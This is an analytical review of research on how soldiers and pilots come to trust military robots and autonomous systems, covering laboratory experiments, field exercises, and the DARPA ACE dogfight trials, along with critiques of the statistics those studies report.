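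Wood illustrates the point with his Labrador, Buddy. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including searching for possible food and closing in on food that Buddy knows is there. When Buddy is closing in, he needs to be leashed at once because the food might be poisonous. Wood could tell a stranger that this kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know Buddy's other sniffing well enough to compare. Similarly, an operator who has spent months with one robot might notice that it is hesitating more than usual, which a newcomer would see only as slow movement.

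In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Wood extends the argument from prediction to trust. He argues that people trust one another without seeing inside each other's minds, and that a system can likewise earn trust without being transparent if it performs well under many test conditions. A wrong explanation, in his view, may damage trust more than no explanation, because the system has failed at something it was supposed to do. But he accepts that added transparency can help handlers use a system responsibly, and that good explanation methods may reduce some of the worst risks.

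### How far the dog analogy goes

Wood's argument is strongest for behaviour that a handler sees often and much weaker for rare failures. If the scouting robot misses the mines on one mined lane in 1,000, a handler who has taken it through 200 mined lanes has an 82% chance of never having encountered a miss. Her familiarity might make her more confident without making her any better at recognising the next failure. Training could help if instructors deliberately showed her failures.

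Software also changes in ways that dogs don't. A developer can replace the robot's mine detector overnight, and the handler may not notice until the robot behaves differently. The National Academies say that as a learning system's abilities change, people's understanding of it falls out of date, so people need more information from the display.

The handler approach also needs a lot of people. Wood proposes a dedicated handler for each system, or perhaps for a small group of linked systems. However, Bhaskara notes that a main aim of autonomy in military aviation is to have fewer operators or one person supervising several aircraft. If the robot's handler is wounded, someone who hardly knows the robot will need to understand its messages immediately.

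The experiments count against the broadest version of Wood's claim. Mercado and colleagues' participants had used the agent only briefly, yet the reasoning and uncertainty information helped them reject its mistakes. But they were working at a computer, not under fire. The students in the 2024 experiment saw an explanation that revealed the machine's errors and still didn't catch more of them, which is close to what Wood feared. A direct test would give the same wrong reports to soldiers who had trained with one robot for several weeks and to soldiers with less training but better explanations, and compare the results.

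### Displays for now and explanations for later

The National Academies make a distinction that keeps part of Wood's argument without giving up on transparency. Display transparency helps a person understand in real time what a system is doing, while explainability gives the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. The committee thinks people making fast military decisions will mostly rely on the display, and that explanations will mainly improve their understanding for the next mission, unless they have time to study one before deciding.

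On the lane, the display should show "no thermal image for the last 40 metres", because the leader can read it in two seconds and it affects whether she sends someone to look. A heatmap of the soil, or an account of why the robot chose the left side, belongs in the debriefing, where engineers could use it to find a fault and the leader could use it to learn which kinds of ground cause the robot to make errors. This is close to the division Wood wants, but it includes the leader in the debriefing as well as the engineers.

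The committee reports that researchers disagree about how much information a soldier can use during action. Some expect real-time displays to become more important with machines that learn. Others think that soldiers in combat will be too busy to evaluate a machine at all, so they will have to learn what they need in training, briefings and debriefings. Bhaskara called for tests of whether time pressure or extra work would remove the benefits seen in the laboratory, and the 2024 paper still lists the lack of competing tasks as a limitation.

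Some explanations are most useful before a mission. The committee recommends research on quick ways to show people how a system's behaviour has changed, starting from what they already know. After an update to the scouting robot, for example, a briefing might tell the leader that it now finds plastic mines more often but also stops more often on stony ground. She could then practise on a few lanes where instructors had buried plastic mines and scattered stones before relying on the new software.

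## Laboratory experiments on whether military users' trust follows reliability

A squad leader also judges a robot by watching how well it works. In general, people trust machines more when the machines perform better. Hancock and colleagues showed this for robots in a 2011 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues, reports that in the meta-analysis the robot's performance affected trust more than the user's expertise or personality, the type of robot, or the surroundings. In 2016 Schaefer and colleagues found much the same for automation in general, except that users' feelings about the automation mattered about as much as its performance.

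Hancock and colleagues published an update in 2021. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) lists the update's correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Kalluri's paper describes a computer model that contains no new data from people.

| Influence | Correlation with trust | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 66 |
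| Robot's other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 24 |
| User's ability | 0.27 | 12 |
| Team factors | 0.27 | 8 |
| User's characteristics, such as a tendency to trust | 0.22 | 19 |
| Task factors | 0.17 | 13 |

Kalluri gives the total as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The larger number is the sum of the last column, which may count some studies more than once.

Trust can correlate highly with reliability without being calibrated. If users believed that a 50% reliable robot was 70% reliable and a 70% reliable robot was 90% reliable, their trust would correlate perfectly with reliability, but they would over-trust both robots.

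Few participants in this kind of research are soldiers. The closest available count comes from Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), who reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. About half of the experiments used a military task. Twelve recruited non-experts, typically students or local residents, four recruited nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and car drivers, and one didn't describe its participants. According to Konaev and colleagues, defence researchers have spent less effort on studying trust in human-machine teams than on technical features meant to "build trust into the system".

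### Trust after a visible error

The US Army's Autonomous Squad Member project, which produced the squad-robot displays described earlier, ended with an experiment on robot mistakes. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) asked people to look out for targets while watching a simulated squad and its small robot cross a training course. The simulated soldiers always reacted correctly to events on the course, but the robot sometimes misread the events and did the wrong thing. It always gave the result it expected and a reason for its action. In some runs it also explained the logic behind its decision.

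The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that people who saw the robot make an error trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable, however much it explained. Their ratings recovered slowly as long as it made no more errors. They also remained less confident in their own assessments of the robot for the rest of the experiment. A fuller explanation raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither the errors nor the explanations affected how many targets people spotted or how hard they felt they were working.

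The size of these effects is hard to judge because the Army Research Laboratory gives no sample size or effect sizes. It also doesn't describe the participants as soldiers. It compares people who saw an error with people who never did, but Wright, Chen and Lakhmani describe a design in which every participant saw both reliable and unreliable robots, so it is unclear which comparison showed the slow recovery. The basic result is still plausible because other researchers have found it too. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reports a significant loss of trust after a robot guide failed once.

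The robot's mistakes were also unusually easy to see because the soldiers beside it were doing the right thing, which may have made the loss of trust worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Madhavan and Wiegmann, who suggested that trust falls when a machine fails at a task that looks easy to the user. For example, a squad leader might lose more trust in a robot that misses a mine she can see from the path than in one that misses a deeply buried mine.

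Slow recovery can look like a grudge, but it may be reasonable. Suppose a leader knows nothing about a robot and estimates its reliability with a standard rule for short records:

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

After ten successes, her estimate is 11/12, or 92%. If the robot then fails once, her estimate drops to 11/13, or 85%, and it takes 11 more successes in a row to get back to 92%. The failure changes her estimate 11 times as much as another success would have. Kalluri reports that in the 2021 meta-analysis, failures reduced trust about one and a half times as much as successes raised it, but an imbalance of that size isn't evidence that people overreact.

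If a robot has succeeded in 2,970 of 3,000 realistic tests, one more failure lowers its estimated success rate from 99.0% to just under 99.0%. A leader who knows those results and stops using the robot after that failure is under-trusting it, unless something about the failure shows that her lane differs from the test lanes.

### A difference of 20 percentage points

Two experiments with military personnel at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared automation that was 90% reliable with automation that was 70% reliable. The less reliable automation makes three times as many errors, which would matter a great deal to a squad.

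In the first experiment, Wilson and colleagues recruited 22 soldiers who operate Gray Eagle or Shadow drones. Each flew a one-hour mission in the Army's drone simulator, searching a busy civilian area for an important target. Meanwhile, an automated system sent alerts about enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to look at each location and confirm or reject the alert. Half the operators received alerts that were false 10% of the time, and the other half received alerts that were false 30% of the time.

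Afterwards the operators filled in two standard trust questionnaires, and neither showed a difference between the groups. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if accuracy had no effect on trust. One result is printed as t(20) = 3.0, p = .77, which can't be right, because a t of 3.0 would give a p-value of about .007 and be good evidence that the groups differed. A p-value of .77 fits a t of 0.30, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The report has at least one other numerical error, since it gives the average age as 28.5 in one group, 28.1 in the other and 35.6 overall.

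Even with the correction, the result is weak evidence that accuracy made no difference. Wilson and colleagues had planned to test 34 operators, but the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted recruitment. They expected the groups to differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. With 11 people in each group, they had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a difference that large and about a 20% chance of detecting a difference half that size. They estimated the difference at less than 0.2 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction.

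Some answers did differ. Operators with the 90% system agreed more strongly that it "analyzes problems consistently", so they seem to have noticed that it was better. They also agreed more strongly that when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves, which is closer to what a commander wants to know than a general trust score. However, Wilson and colleagues don't report how many individual statements they compared. Testing 20 unrelated statements at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none exists.

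The operators' fatigue also seemed to affect their trust. Most had started their day at about 5:30 a.m. and arrived at the laboratory at about 6 p.m. Trust in the two systems differed by 0.41 points among operators who reported low fatigue after the mission, 1.38 points among those who reported medium fatigue, and 5.02 points among those who reported high fatigue. Tired operators trusted the good system more than fresher operators did, and trusted the bad one less.

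This finding would be important if it held up, because one might expect exhausted soldiers to rely on any machine available. Wilson and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results, including one in which sleep-deprived people became more sensitive to a decision aid's failures. One explanation is that checking a machine is extra work, so a tired person stops doing it and relies on their own judgement if the machine has proved unreliable.

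But the analysis divides 22 people into six groups, an average of fewer than four per group. The operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so an hour of false alarms could have affected those ratings. Wilson and colleagues say in their discussion that the experiment supports accuracy as a key factor, but the safer reading is the one in their abstract, that the change in accuracy did not produce different levels of trust.

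The second experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (November 2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley tested 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and answer radio calls at the same time on a computer. They could hand any of these jobs to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

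The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they regarded both as good enough. By Okamura and Yamada's test, relying equally on both versions may have been correct, because someone doing four jobs at once may well do each of them worse than automation that is 70% reliable. Task scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time that the automation was on.

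The aviators may also have had too little time to notice the difference in reliability, since each spent only about ten minutes with each version while busy with other things. Ranes and colleagues set the reliability by adjusting how quickly and how closely the automation performed each job, which is harder to spot than a false report of an enemy vehicle. The result is weak evidence of how the same people would behave after a month with one system, or with automation that was wrong half the time.

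The report also does not compare trust ratings at the two levels of reliability, so it can help show whether reliance followed reliability, but not whether trust did.

### When trust does follow accuracy

A larger difference in accuracy produced a much clearer result in a fighter simulator. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator on missions to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets. A score above 80% meant that the participant should treat the target as real, not a decoy. Participants could accept the score or look at each aircraft's readings separately.

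Scielzo and Lin describe four missions with different patterns of accuracy:

- all five recommendations correct;
- three correct, then two wrong;
- three wrong, then two correct;
- all five wrong.

Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale during each mission. The average was 3.82 for the two missions that began with correct recommendations and 2.37 for the two that began with wrong ones. Participants also followed the recommendations more often in the missions that began with correct ones.

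This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that people with military experience can adjust their trust to a machine's performance, though Scielzo and Lin pooled the pilots with the novices for the main analysis. The conditions made the adjustment easy, because the difference in reliability was large. On average, 80% of the recommendations were correct in the two missions that began well and 20% in the other two, a gap three times as large as in the Aeromedical Research Laboratory's experiments. Participants were also told after each decision whether the target had been real, whereas a squad leader who walks around a suspected mine may never find out whether it was one.

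The trust ratings followed the system's accuracy at the start of a mission more than its overall accuracy. Trust in the system that was right three times and then wrong twice didn't differ significantly from trust in the system that was always right. This is partly because the average includes ratings that participants gave before the first error. But Scielzo and Lin also report that a change in accuracy during a mission didn't significantly change trust. On a real mission, a leader could keep trusting a robot that worked well on the first three lanes even after fog or a new type of mine made it unreliable.

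The finding needs to be replicated, because the paper's design table gives a different pattern of accuracy for two of the missions. Scielzo and Lin also work for CAE, the flight simulator maker that funded the study. The pilots' average age was 50, so they may differ from the people who will fly with such aircraft.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment for the US Air Force in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones without feedback. The drones labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy, and the students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one of the four was right only 70% of the time.

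Students who received no information about accuracy trusted the unreliable drone about as much as the three perfect ones, and checked all four about equally often. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity. Other students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and found out after every decision whether they had been right. They trusted the unreliable drone less than the perfect ones. Because these students received both kinds of information, the experiment can't show which one worked.

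Although their trust improved, the students who had the extra information made only slightly more accurate decisions than those who didn't, and both groups did worse with the unreliable drone. A platoon with four robots could face the same problem if one develops a fault. Soldiers might keep trusting the faulty robot because the others work, or stop using all four. Earlier laboratory work that Shaw cites found the second pattern, with one unreliable aid lowering trust in similar aids that worked well.

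### Stated trust and actual reliance

Soldiers' answers to a trust questionnaire may not predict whether they rely on a machine. Ranes and colleagues asked the aviators before the experiment how much they generally trusted automation, and after each trial how much they had trusted the automation in that trial. Aviators who were more trusting in general also gave the automation higher trust ratings, but neither answer predicted how long they kept it switched on (all p-values were above .48).

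The type of job made a much bigger difference. The 17 aviators completed 68 trials, and in each trial they had at least one chance to hand any of the four jobs to the automation without waiting for a prompt. They handed over resource management in 59 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when they felt busier.

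Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap". The evidence is good enough to show that questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what people do, but not that trust has no effect. With one pair of scores from each of 17 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, which would be large enough to matter to an army, a study of that size would fail to detect it about four times in five. Repeated trials improve the odds of detecting it, but four trials by the same aviator provide less evidence than one trial by each of four aviators.

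The questionnaire may also be part of the problem. Both Aeromedical Research Laboratory studies used a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Seven items concern trust and five concern distrust, and researchers usually reverse the distrust scores and add up all 12. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) analysed 503 completed checklists from six Army experiments and found that the two sets of items measure separate but related attitudes. A soldier who finds a robot both dependable and alarming can get about the same total as one who has no strong opinion, yet the two may behave very differently when the robot reports "clear".

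Soldiers and students also get tired of filling in forms. Wright, Fiore and colleagues discarded 101 of their 604 checklists for reasons that included missing answers, the same answer to every item, and contradictory answers. Studies that keep every form will probably underestimate the link between trust and behaviour.

Other experiments have found a link between trust and compliance. In the F-16 simulator, Scielzo and Lin found a correlation of 0.48 between trust on a questionnaire after each mission and how often participants followed the recommendations. This contradicts the aviators' results less than it seems to, because the calculation combines missions with good and bad advice. Good advice could have raised both trust and compliance, producing a correlation even if trust didn't influence what people did. To test whether trust itself matters, researchers would have to compare people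 who received equally good advice but trusted it to different degrees. The trust ratings that participants entered during the missions showed no significant relationship with compliance.

The reason for someone's trust may matter as much as the amount. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, whereas trust based on its transparency made them reject more of its mistakes. Two soldiers could therefore give a robot the same trust score but differ in how well they catch its errors.

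### How much a soldier can learn from experience

All these experiments give people only brief exposure to a machine, as does much military training. Even someone who sees every result, remembers it accurately and has no biases can learn only a limited amount about a machine's reliability from a few uses.

Suppose a robot is right 70% of the time and a leader uses it ten times. The chance that it gets at least nine right, and so looks 90% reliable or better, is

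10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.15

About one leader in seven would therefore see a record that makes the robot look far better than it is. This table shows that a record can also make the robot look worse than it is.

| True reliability | What the user sees | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | At least 9 successes in 10 uses | 15% |
| 90% | No more than 7 successes in 10 uses | 7% |
| 99% | No failures in 100 uses | 37% |
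| 99.9% | No failures in 100 uses | 90% |

If two soldiers each try a robot ten times, and one robot is 70% reliable and the other 90%, the less reliable robot has a 19% chance of doing at least as well. So if a study leaves failures to chance, some participants will experience the reverse of what the researchers intended.

More practice solves this problem fairly quickly. A leader who accepts a robot only if it fails at most four times in 30 uses would have a 3% chance of accepting a robot that works 70% of the time and an 82% chance of accepting one that works 90% of the time. Kalluri cites an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators matched their trust to the reliability they observed within about 20 interactions, though this depended on how clear the feedback was. A week of training with clear results after each run might be enough for a squad to tell a poor robot from a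 fairly good one.

A leader's own experience with a robot would not be enough to judge how often rare failures happen, because a robot that works 99% of the time and one that works 99.9% of the time will both often get through 100 uses without a failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely before she starts, then after 100 perfect uses she should still give about a 29% chance that she has the 99% robot, which fails ten times as often.

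Leaders with identical robots will also come to different conclusions. If 100 squad leaders each use a robot 100 times, and it works 99% of the time, about 37 will see no failures, another 37 will see one, and 26 will see two or more. Those who saw no failures may call the robot flawless, while those who saw two or more may want to leave it behind. All would be describing their experience honestly, but a survey would show wide disagreement about equally reliable robots.

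The calculation assumes that a leader discovers every failure. If she discovers only half of a 70% reliable robot's errors and counts the rest as successes, the robot will look 85% reliable however long she uses it, and more experience will make her more confident in the wrong figure. This is a particular danger with mine detection, because a squad can walk past a missed mine without stepping on it.

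Soldiers therefore need other people's results as well as their own. The 100 leaders' combined record would contain 10,000 uses and about 100 failures, enough to estimate a failure rate of roughly 0.8% to 1.2% if someone checks the robot's reports and the conditions are similar. An army could give each squad that figure and the conditions it applies to, and correct it when the software or the enemy's mines change. Shaw found that students could use such figures to decide which drone deserved more trust, at least when they also received feedback.

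Showing soldiers deliberate failures in training could also mislead them. If a robot that normally fails once in 1,000 uses is made to fail once in five during an exercise, every squad will see several failures in a few days. But the soldiers will also learn to expect failures 20% of the time, and may stop using the robot when it could protect them. Instructors would have to tell them the real failure rate, but none of these experiments tested whether soldiers would believe that figure over the failures they had seen.

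## Field exercises and live trials with soldiers and pilots

In a field exercise, researchers can see whether soldiers keep using a robot when it breaks down in ways no experimenter planned. To find out whether trust changes with reliability, they have to record both how often the robot fails and how much the soldiers trust it, but few field trials have published both.

### CaTE's research with 114 soldiers

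The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory in New Jersey set out to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots and drones. It did the work for CaTE, the Pentagon-backed centre that also issued the 2025 guidebook on autonomous weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues gathered data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questions |
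|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and armed four-legged robot | After the simulation |
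| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks; 11 of them used an armed drone with simulated munitions | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and an AI mission planner in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones, and 6 worked with an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, and after using the weapon |

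The live-fire event came closest to testing whether trust follows reliability. The 18 drone users worked in three groups, which had varying success dropping rounds on fixed targets. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its sights and finished a round of practice.

If the soldiers' trust was calibrated, it should have risen most, or fallen least, in the group whose drone succeeded most often. Mezzacappa and colleagues could have checked this, because the soldiers filled in questionnaires after training and again after using the drone. However, their 2025 paper doesn't report the groups' success rates or trust scores. It also doesn't explain whether the researchers arranged the differences in success or the drones happened to perform differently.

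Publishing the scores would show whether trust changed in the right direction, but not whether it changed by the right amount. If trust in the worst drone fell from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, researchers couldn't tell whether 3 was still too high, because nobody knows what score corresponds to a 20% hit rate. They could instead ask each soldier to predict how many of the next ten drops would hit, and compare that number with the actual hits.

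The groups were also small. If each had six soldiers, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust only if the difference was at least about 1.8 standard deviations, almost twice what Wilson and colleagues had hoped to find among drone operators. The breakages also make a loss of trust harder to interpret, because a soldier may lose trust in a drone that misses its targets or in one that falls apart, and the two problems need different repairs.

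The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones didn't cover battle. Soldiers used it to compare an AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as staying hidden, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. Mezzacappa and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the responses from the virtual, force-on-force and engineering events to look for groups of answers that rose and fell together. Those events involved 67 soldiers, which is few for this kind of analysis.

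The responses fell into four factors. The first concerned whether the machine follows the mission plan and works properly, the second whether it is negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it consisted of positive statements about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, which they attribute partly to questions that combined two things. For example, a soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous to stand near can't give one answer to a question about whether it is "accurate and safe".

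The laboratory doesn't appear to have published the missing comparison since. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a set of conference slides, lists only the first two factors and otherwise reports mainly what soldiers want from armed robots. Barth (2026), in *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*, describes the trust research again but gives no results from it. He also describes another of the laboratory's experiments, in which soldiers tried eight controllers for remotely driven vehicles and some preferred one controller but performed better with another.

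The researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after a force-on-force exercise. Operators wore body cameras, and both operators and commanders wore audio recorders. These recordings could be more valuable than the questionnaires because they might show an operator checking a drone's report against his own view, or a commander praising a robot and then sending a soldier to do its job. The analysis was unfinished in the 2025 paper, and Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that future funding would support it.

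### Robotic combat vehicles

The Army's Wingman programme paired a crewed Humvee with an armed robotic one. In October 2018, at Fort Benning in Georgia, a crew of soldiers and a crew of marines became the first service members to operate the system. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) includes a log of what went wrong, with entries for every run except one that used blank ammunition.

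Some faults were minor, such as frozen video, but others were alarming. The weapon's aim jumped upward three times while the gunner was pulling the trigger, and on one run the weapon kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch. An operator reversing the robot nearly hit a safety vehicle.

Crew members told the researchers that losing the connection to the robot damaged their trust in it, and that they felt unsafe around the weapon because it was unreliable. The log shows both the lost connections and the weapon's unreliability. This is decent evidence that their distrust had real causes, but without trust ratings for each run, we can't tell whether it rose and fell with the faults. The crews aimed the weapon by remote control because its automatic targeting wasn't available to them, so they were judging the radio link, the screens and the gun mount more than the machine's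 own decisions.

In 2020 the Army ran a larger trial, the Soldier Operational Experiment, at Fort Carson in Colorado. Of the twelve soldiers who took part, four crewed two command vehicles and eight formed four crews for the robotic combat vehicles, each with a gunner and an operator who drove. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the robotic-vehicle crews reached the qualifying score in 23 of 28 live-fire gunnery engagements. The least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures.

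Yet these crews thought poorly of the vehicles. They rated their agreement with statements about them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

| The vehicle is... | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of acting autonomously | 1.43 | 2.00 |

These averages come from very few answers. The operators' average of 1.43 for autonomy and its published spread are consistent with seven responses, six giving the lowest possible score and one giving a 4.

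The soldiers did many jobs by hand even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the reasons included technical faults, worries about safety, a speed limit on the vehicles in autonomous mode, and systems that may not have shown clearly what had gone wrong. They write that some soldiers had "less than optimal trust".

But the soldiers may have trusted the vehicles about as much as they should have. The gunnery scores measure what people and vehicles achieved together, and people did much of the work manually, so the scores don't show how well the vehicles drove themselves. By Okamura and Yamada's test, a crew was right to drive by hand if that was faster and safer. Brewer and colleagues published no separate success rate for the autonomy, so it's impossible to tell whether the soldiers trusted it too little or judged it correctly. An army that assumes they trusted it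 too little might spend money persuading soldiers when the vehicle needs fixing.

The gunners also rated the self-driving poorly, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that they picked up the opinion from the operators. Laboratory experiments with one person at a screen miss this effect. In a platoon, one soldier's bad experience with a robot could shape everyone's opinion of it within a day, and a squad leader's enthusiasm could spread in the same way.

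### The Wingman simulation at West Point

A simulator study with cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, produced nearly the opposite pattern. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, analysed 12 pairs of cadets who used the real Wingman software on a virtual gunnery range. One cadet drove the robot and the other controlled its weapon, while a retired master gunner from the research team acted as commander. After five minutes of training and a practice run, each pair completed two exercises of five engagements each. Targets stayed up for 100 seconds in the first and the Army's standard 50 seconds in the second.

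The pairs reached the qualifying score in 48% of engagements, compared with 82% at Fort Carson. Even so, their average ratings of readiness, confidence and trust mostly fell between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7. Trust in the weapon's automation was the exception, at about 4.5.

The soldiers shot well but distrusted their vehicles, whereas the cadets trusted theirs despite shooting worse. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different experience and answered different questions. The cadets may have been more trusting because a simulated gun can't injure anyone and they had spent less than an hour with the system. Simulator ratings could therefore lead developers to greatly overestimate how much soldiers will trust a real vehicle.

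In the second exercise, Schaefer and colleagues also found that pairs who hit targets faster reported more trust in the weapon's automation, with a correlation of −0.627 between hit time and trust. They call this correlation significant but report a p-value of .060, which is above the usual threshold of .05. A correlation of that size from 12 pairs should give a p-value of about .03, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

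Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that trust was calibrated to the software's reliability. Every pair used the same software, so the study didn't vary its reliability between pairs. The pairs who trusted it more got better results with it, perhaps because they were better shots. A leader whose scouts happen to be good at working with a robot could overrate the robot in the same way.

The U.S. Army announced that crew members and AI agents in the study "demonstrated trust and cohesion while working together". The study measured the cadets' attitudes, voices, faces and heart rates, but not any trust on the part of the AI agents. Schaefer and colleagues describe the work as exploratory.

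### Spot at West Point

Another West Point study took place in the woods rather than in a laboratory. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe it for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the academy. Researchers brought Spot, a bright yellow four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to the summer training of 357 cadets. About three-quarters of the cadets had never used a robot in military training. The researchers spent a couple of minutes explaining what Spot could do and let each platoon decide whether to use it.

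Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. Most of their cadets didn't trust Spot enough to use it until near the end, and some of these platoons never gave it an order. Those that tried it sent it ahead to look at the objective, and later had it climb stairs and check rooms. One cadet recalled that Spot had walked through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty.

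Other platoons had to attack after a long march through thick undergrowth. Several cadets were enthusiastic at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. But they gave up on the robot because it was slower than the platoon, struggled with the terrain and made enough noise to warn the enemy.

The cadets seem to have behaved sensibly, relying more on Spot where it was useful and dropping it where it wasn't, which is roughly what Lee and See mean by functional specificity. But Segars and Rovira don't give trust scores or success rates for the two missions, which differed in length, terrain and purpose as well as in Spot's performance. The training was also graded, so a platoon leader had good reason not to experiment with a machine she had first encountered a few minutes before.

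A larger problem with treating the exercise as evidence about autonomy is that a researcher steered Spot by remote control. When a cadet told Spot to hide behind a tree, the researcher heard the order and moved the robot as if it were responding by itself. Psychologists call this the Wizard of Oz method. Spot can navigate between set points without help, but the researchers used remote control so that it would behave consistently from one platoon to the next.

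The method preserves some of the robot's real weaknesses, including Spot's noise, speed and trouble with undergrowth, so the cadets' complaints about these are good evidence. But it replaces the machine's judgement with a person's. An autonomous robot might misunderstand "behind that Humvee", mistake a dummy for a soldier, or stop because sunlight interfered with its camera. A trained person watching through Spot's cameras would make fewer of these mistakes, and different ones. The cadets who came to trust Spot were therefore responding to a human operator's competence, and might not have trusted it after a week with the real software.

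The method also gives researchers no reliability figure for the autonomy, because a hidden operator stood in for it. They could have set the reliability themselves by having the operator make scheduled mistakes, such as missing one room in five for some platoons and one in twenty for others, and then checked whether the platoons' reliance differed. That would combine the control of a laboratory with the realism of a field exercise, although in a graded exercise the researchers would have to make sure that a planned mistake didn't lower a cadet's grade.

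*The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), another paper on Spot in military training, examined teams' trust in the person controlling the robot. People who trusted that operator more also tended to trust the robot, rely on it and want to use it again. The correlation doesn't show whether trust in the operator or trust in the robot came first, since a robot that performs well makes its operator look good. But it fits the gunners' second-hand opinions at Fort Carson. Most soldiers in a squad will probably never operate the robot, so their trust in it may depend largely on their trust in the operator.

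### Dogfights with a safety pilot

The best-known live trials of military autonomy took place in the air. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in a dogfight. In 2020 one of the programme's AI systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, and in December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that those first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

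By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights, including the first dogfights between an AI-flown aircraft, the X-62A, and crewed F-16s. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch to disengage the AI, but they never had to use it during the dogfights.

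That result is impressive, and the danger was real, but it is weak evidence that takeovers are rare. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights and used identical software, having no takeovers would rule out only a rate of about 13% or more per flight. But Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the series, or almost 5,000 per flight on average.

A safety pilot who leaves the AI in control is also relying on it in an unusual way, because he can take over in an instant. His job is to prevent a crash, not to win, so he would have no reason to intervene if the AI flew safely but lost every fight. A squad leader who follows a scouting robot down a mined lane has no such safeguard, because by the time she learns the robot was wrong, it's too late.

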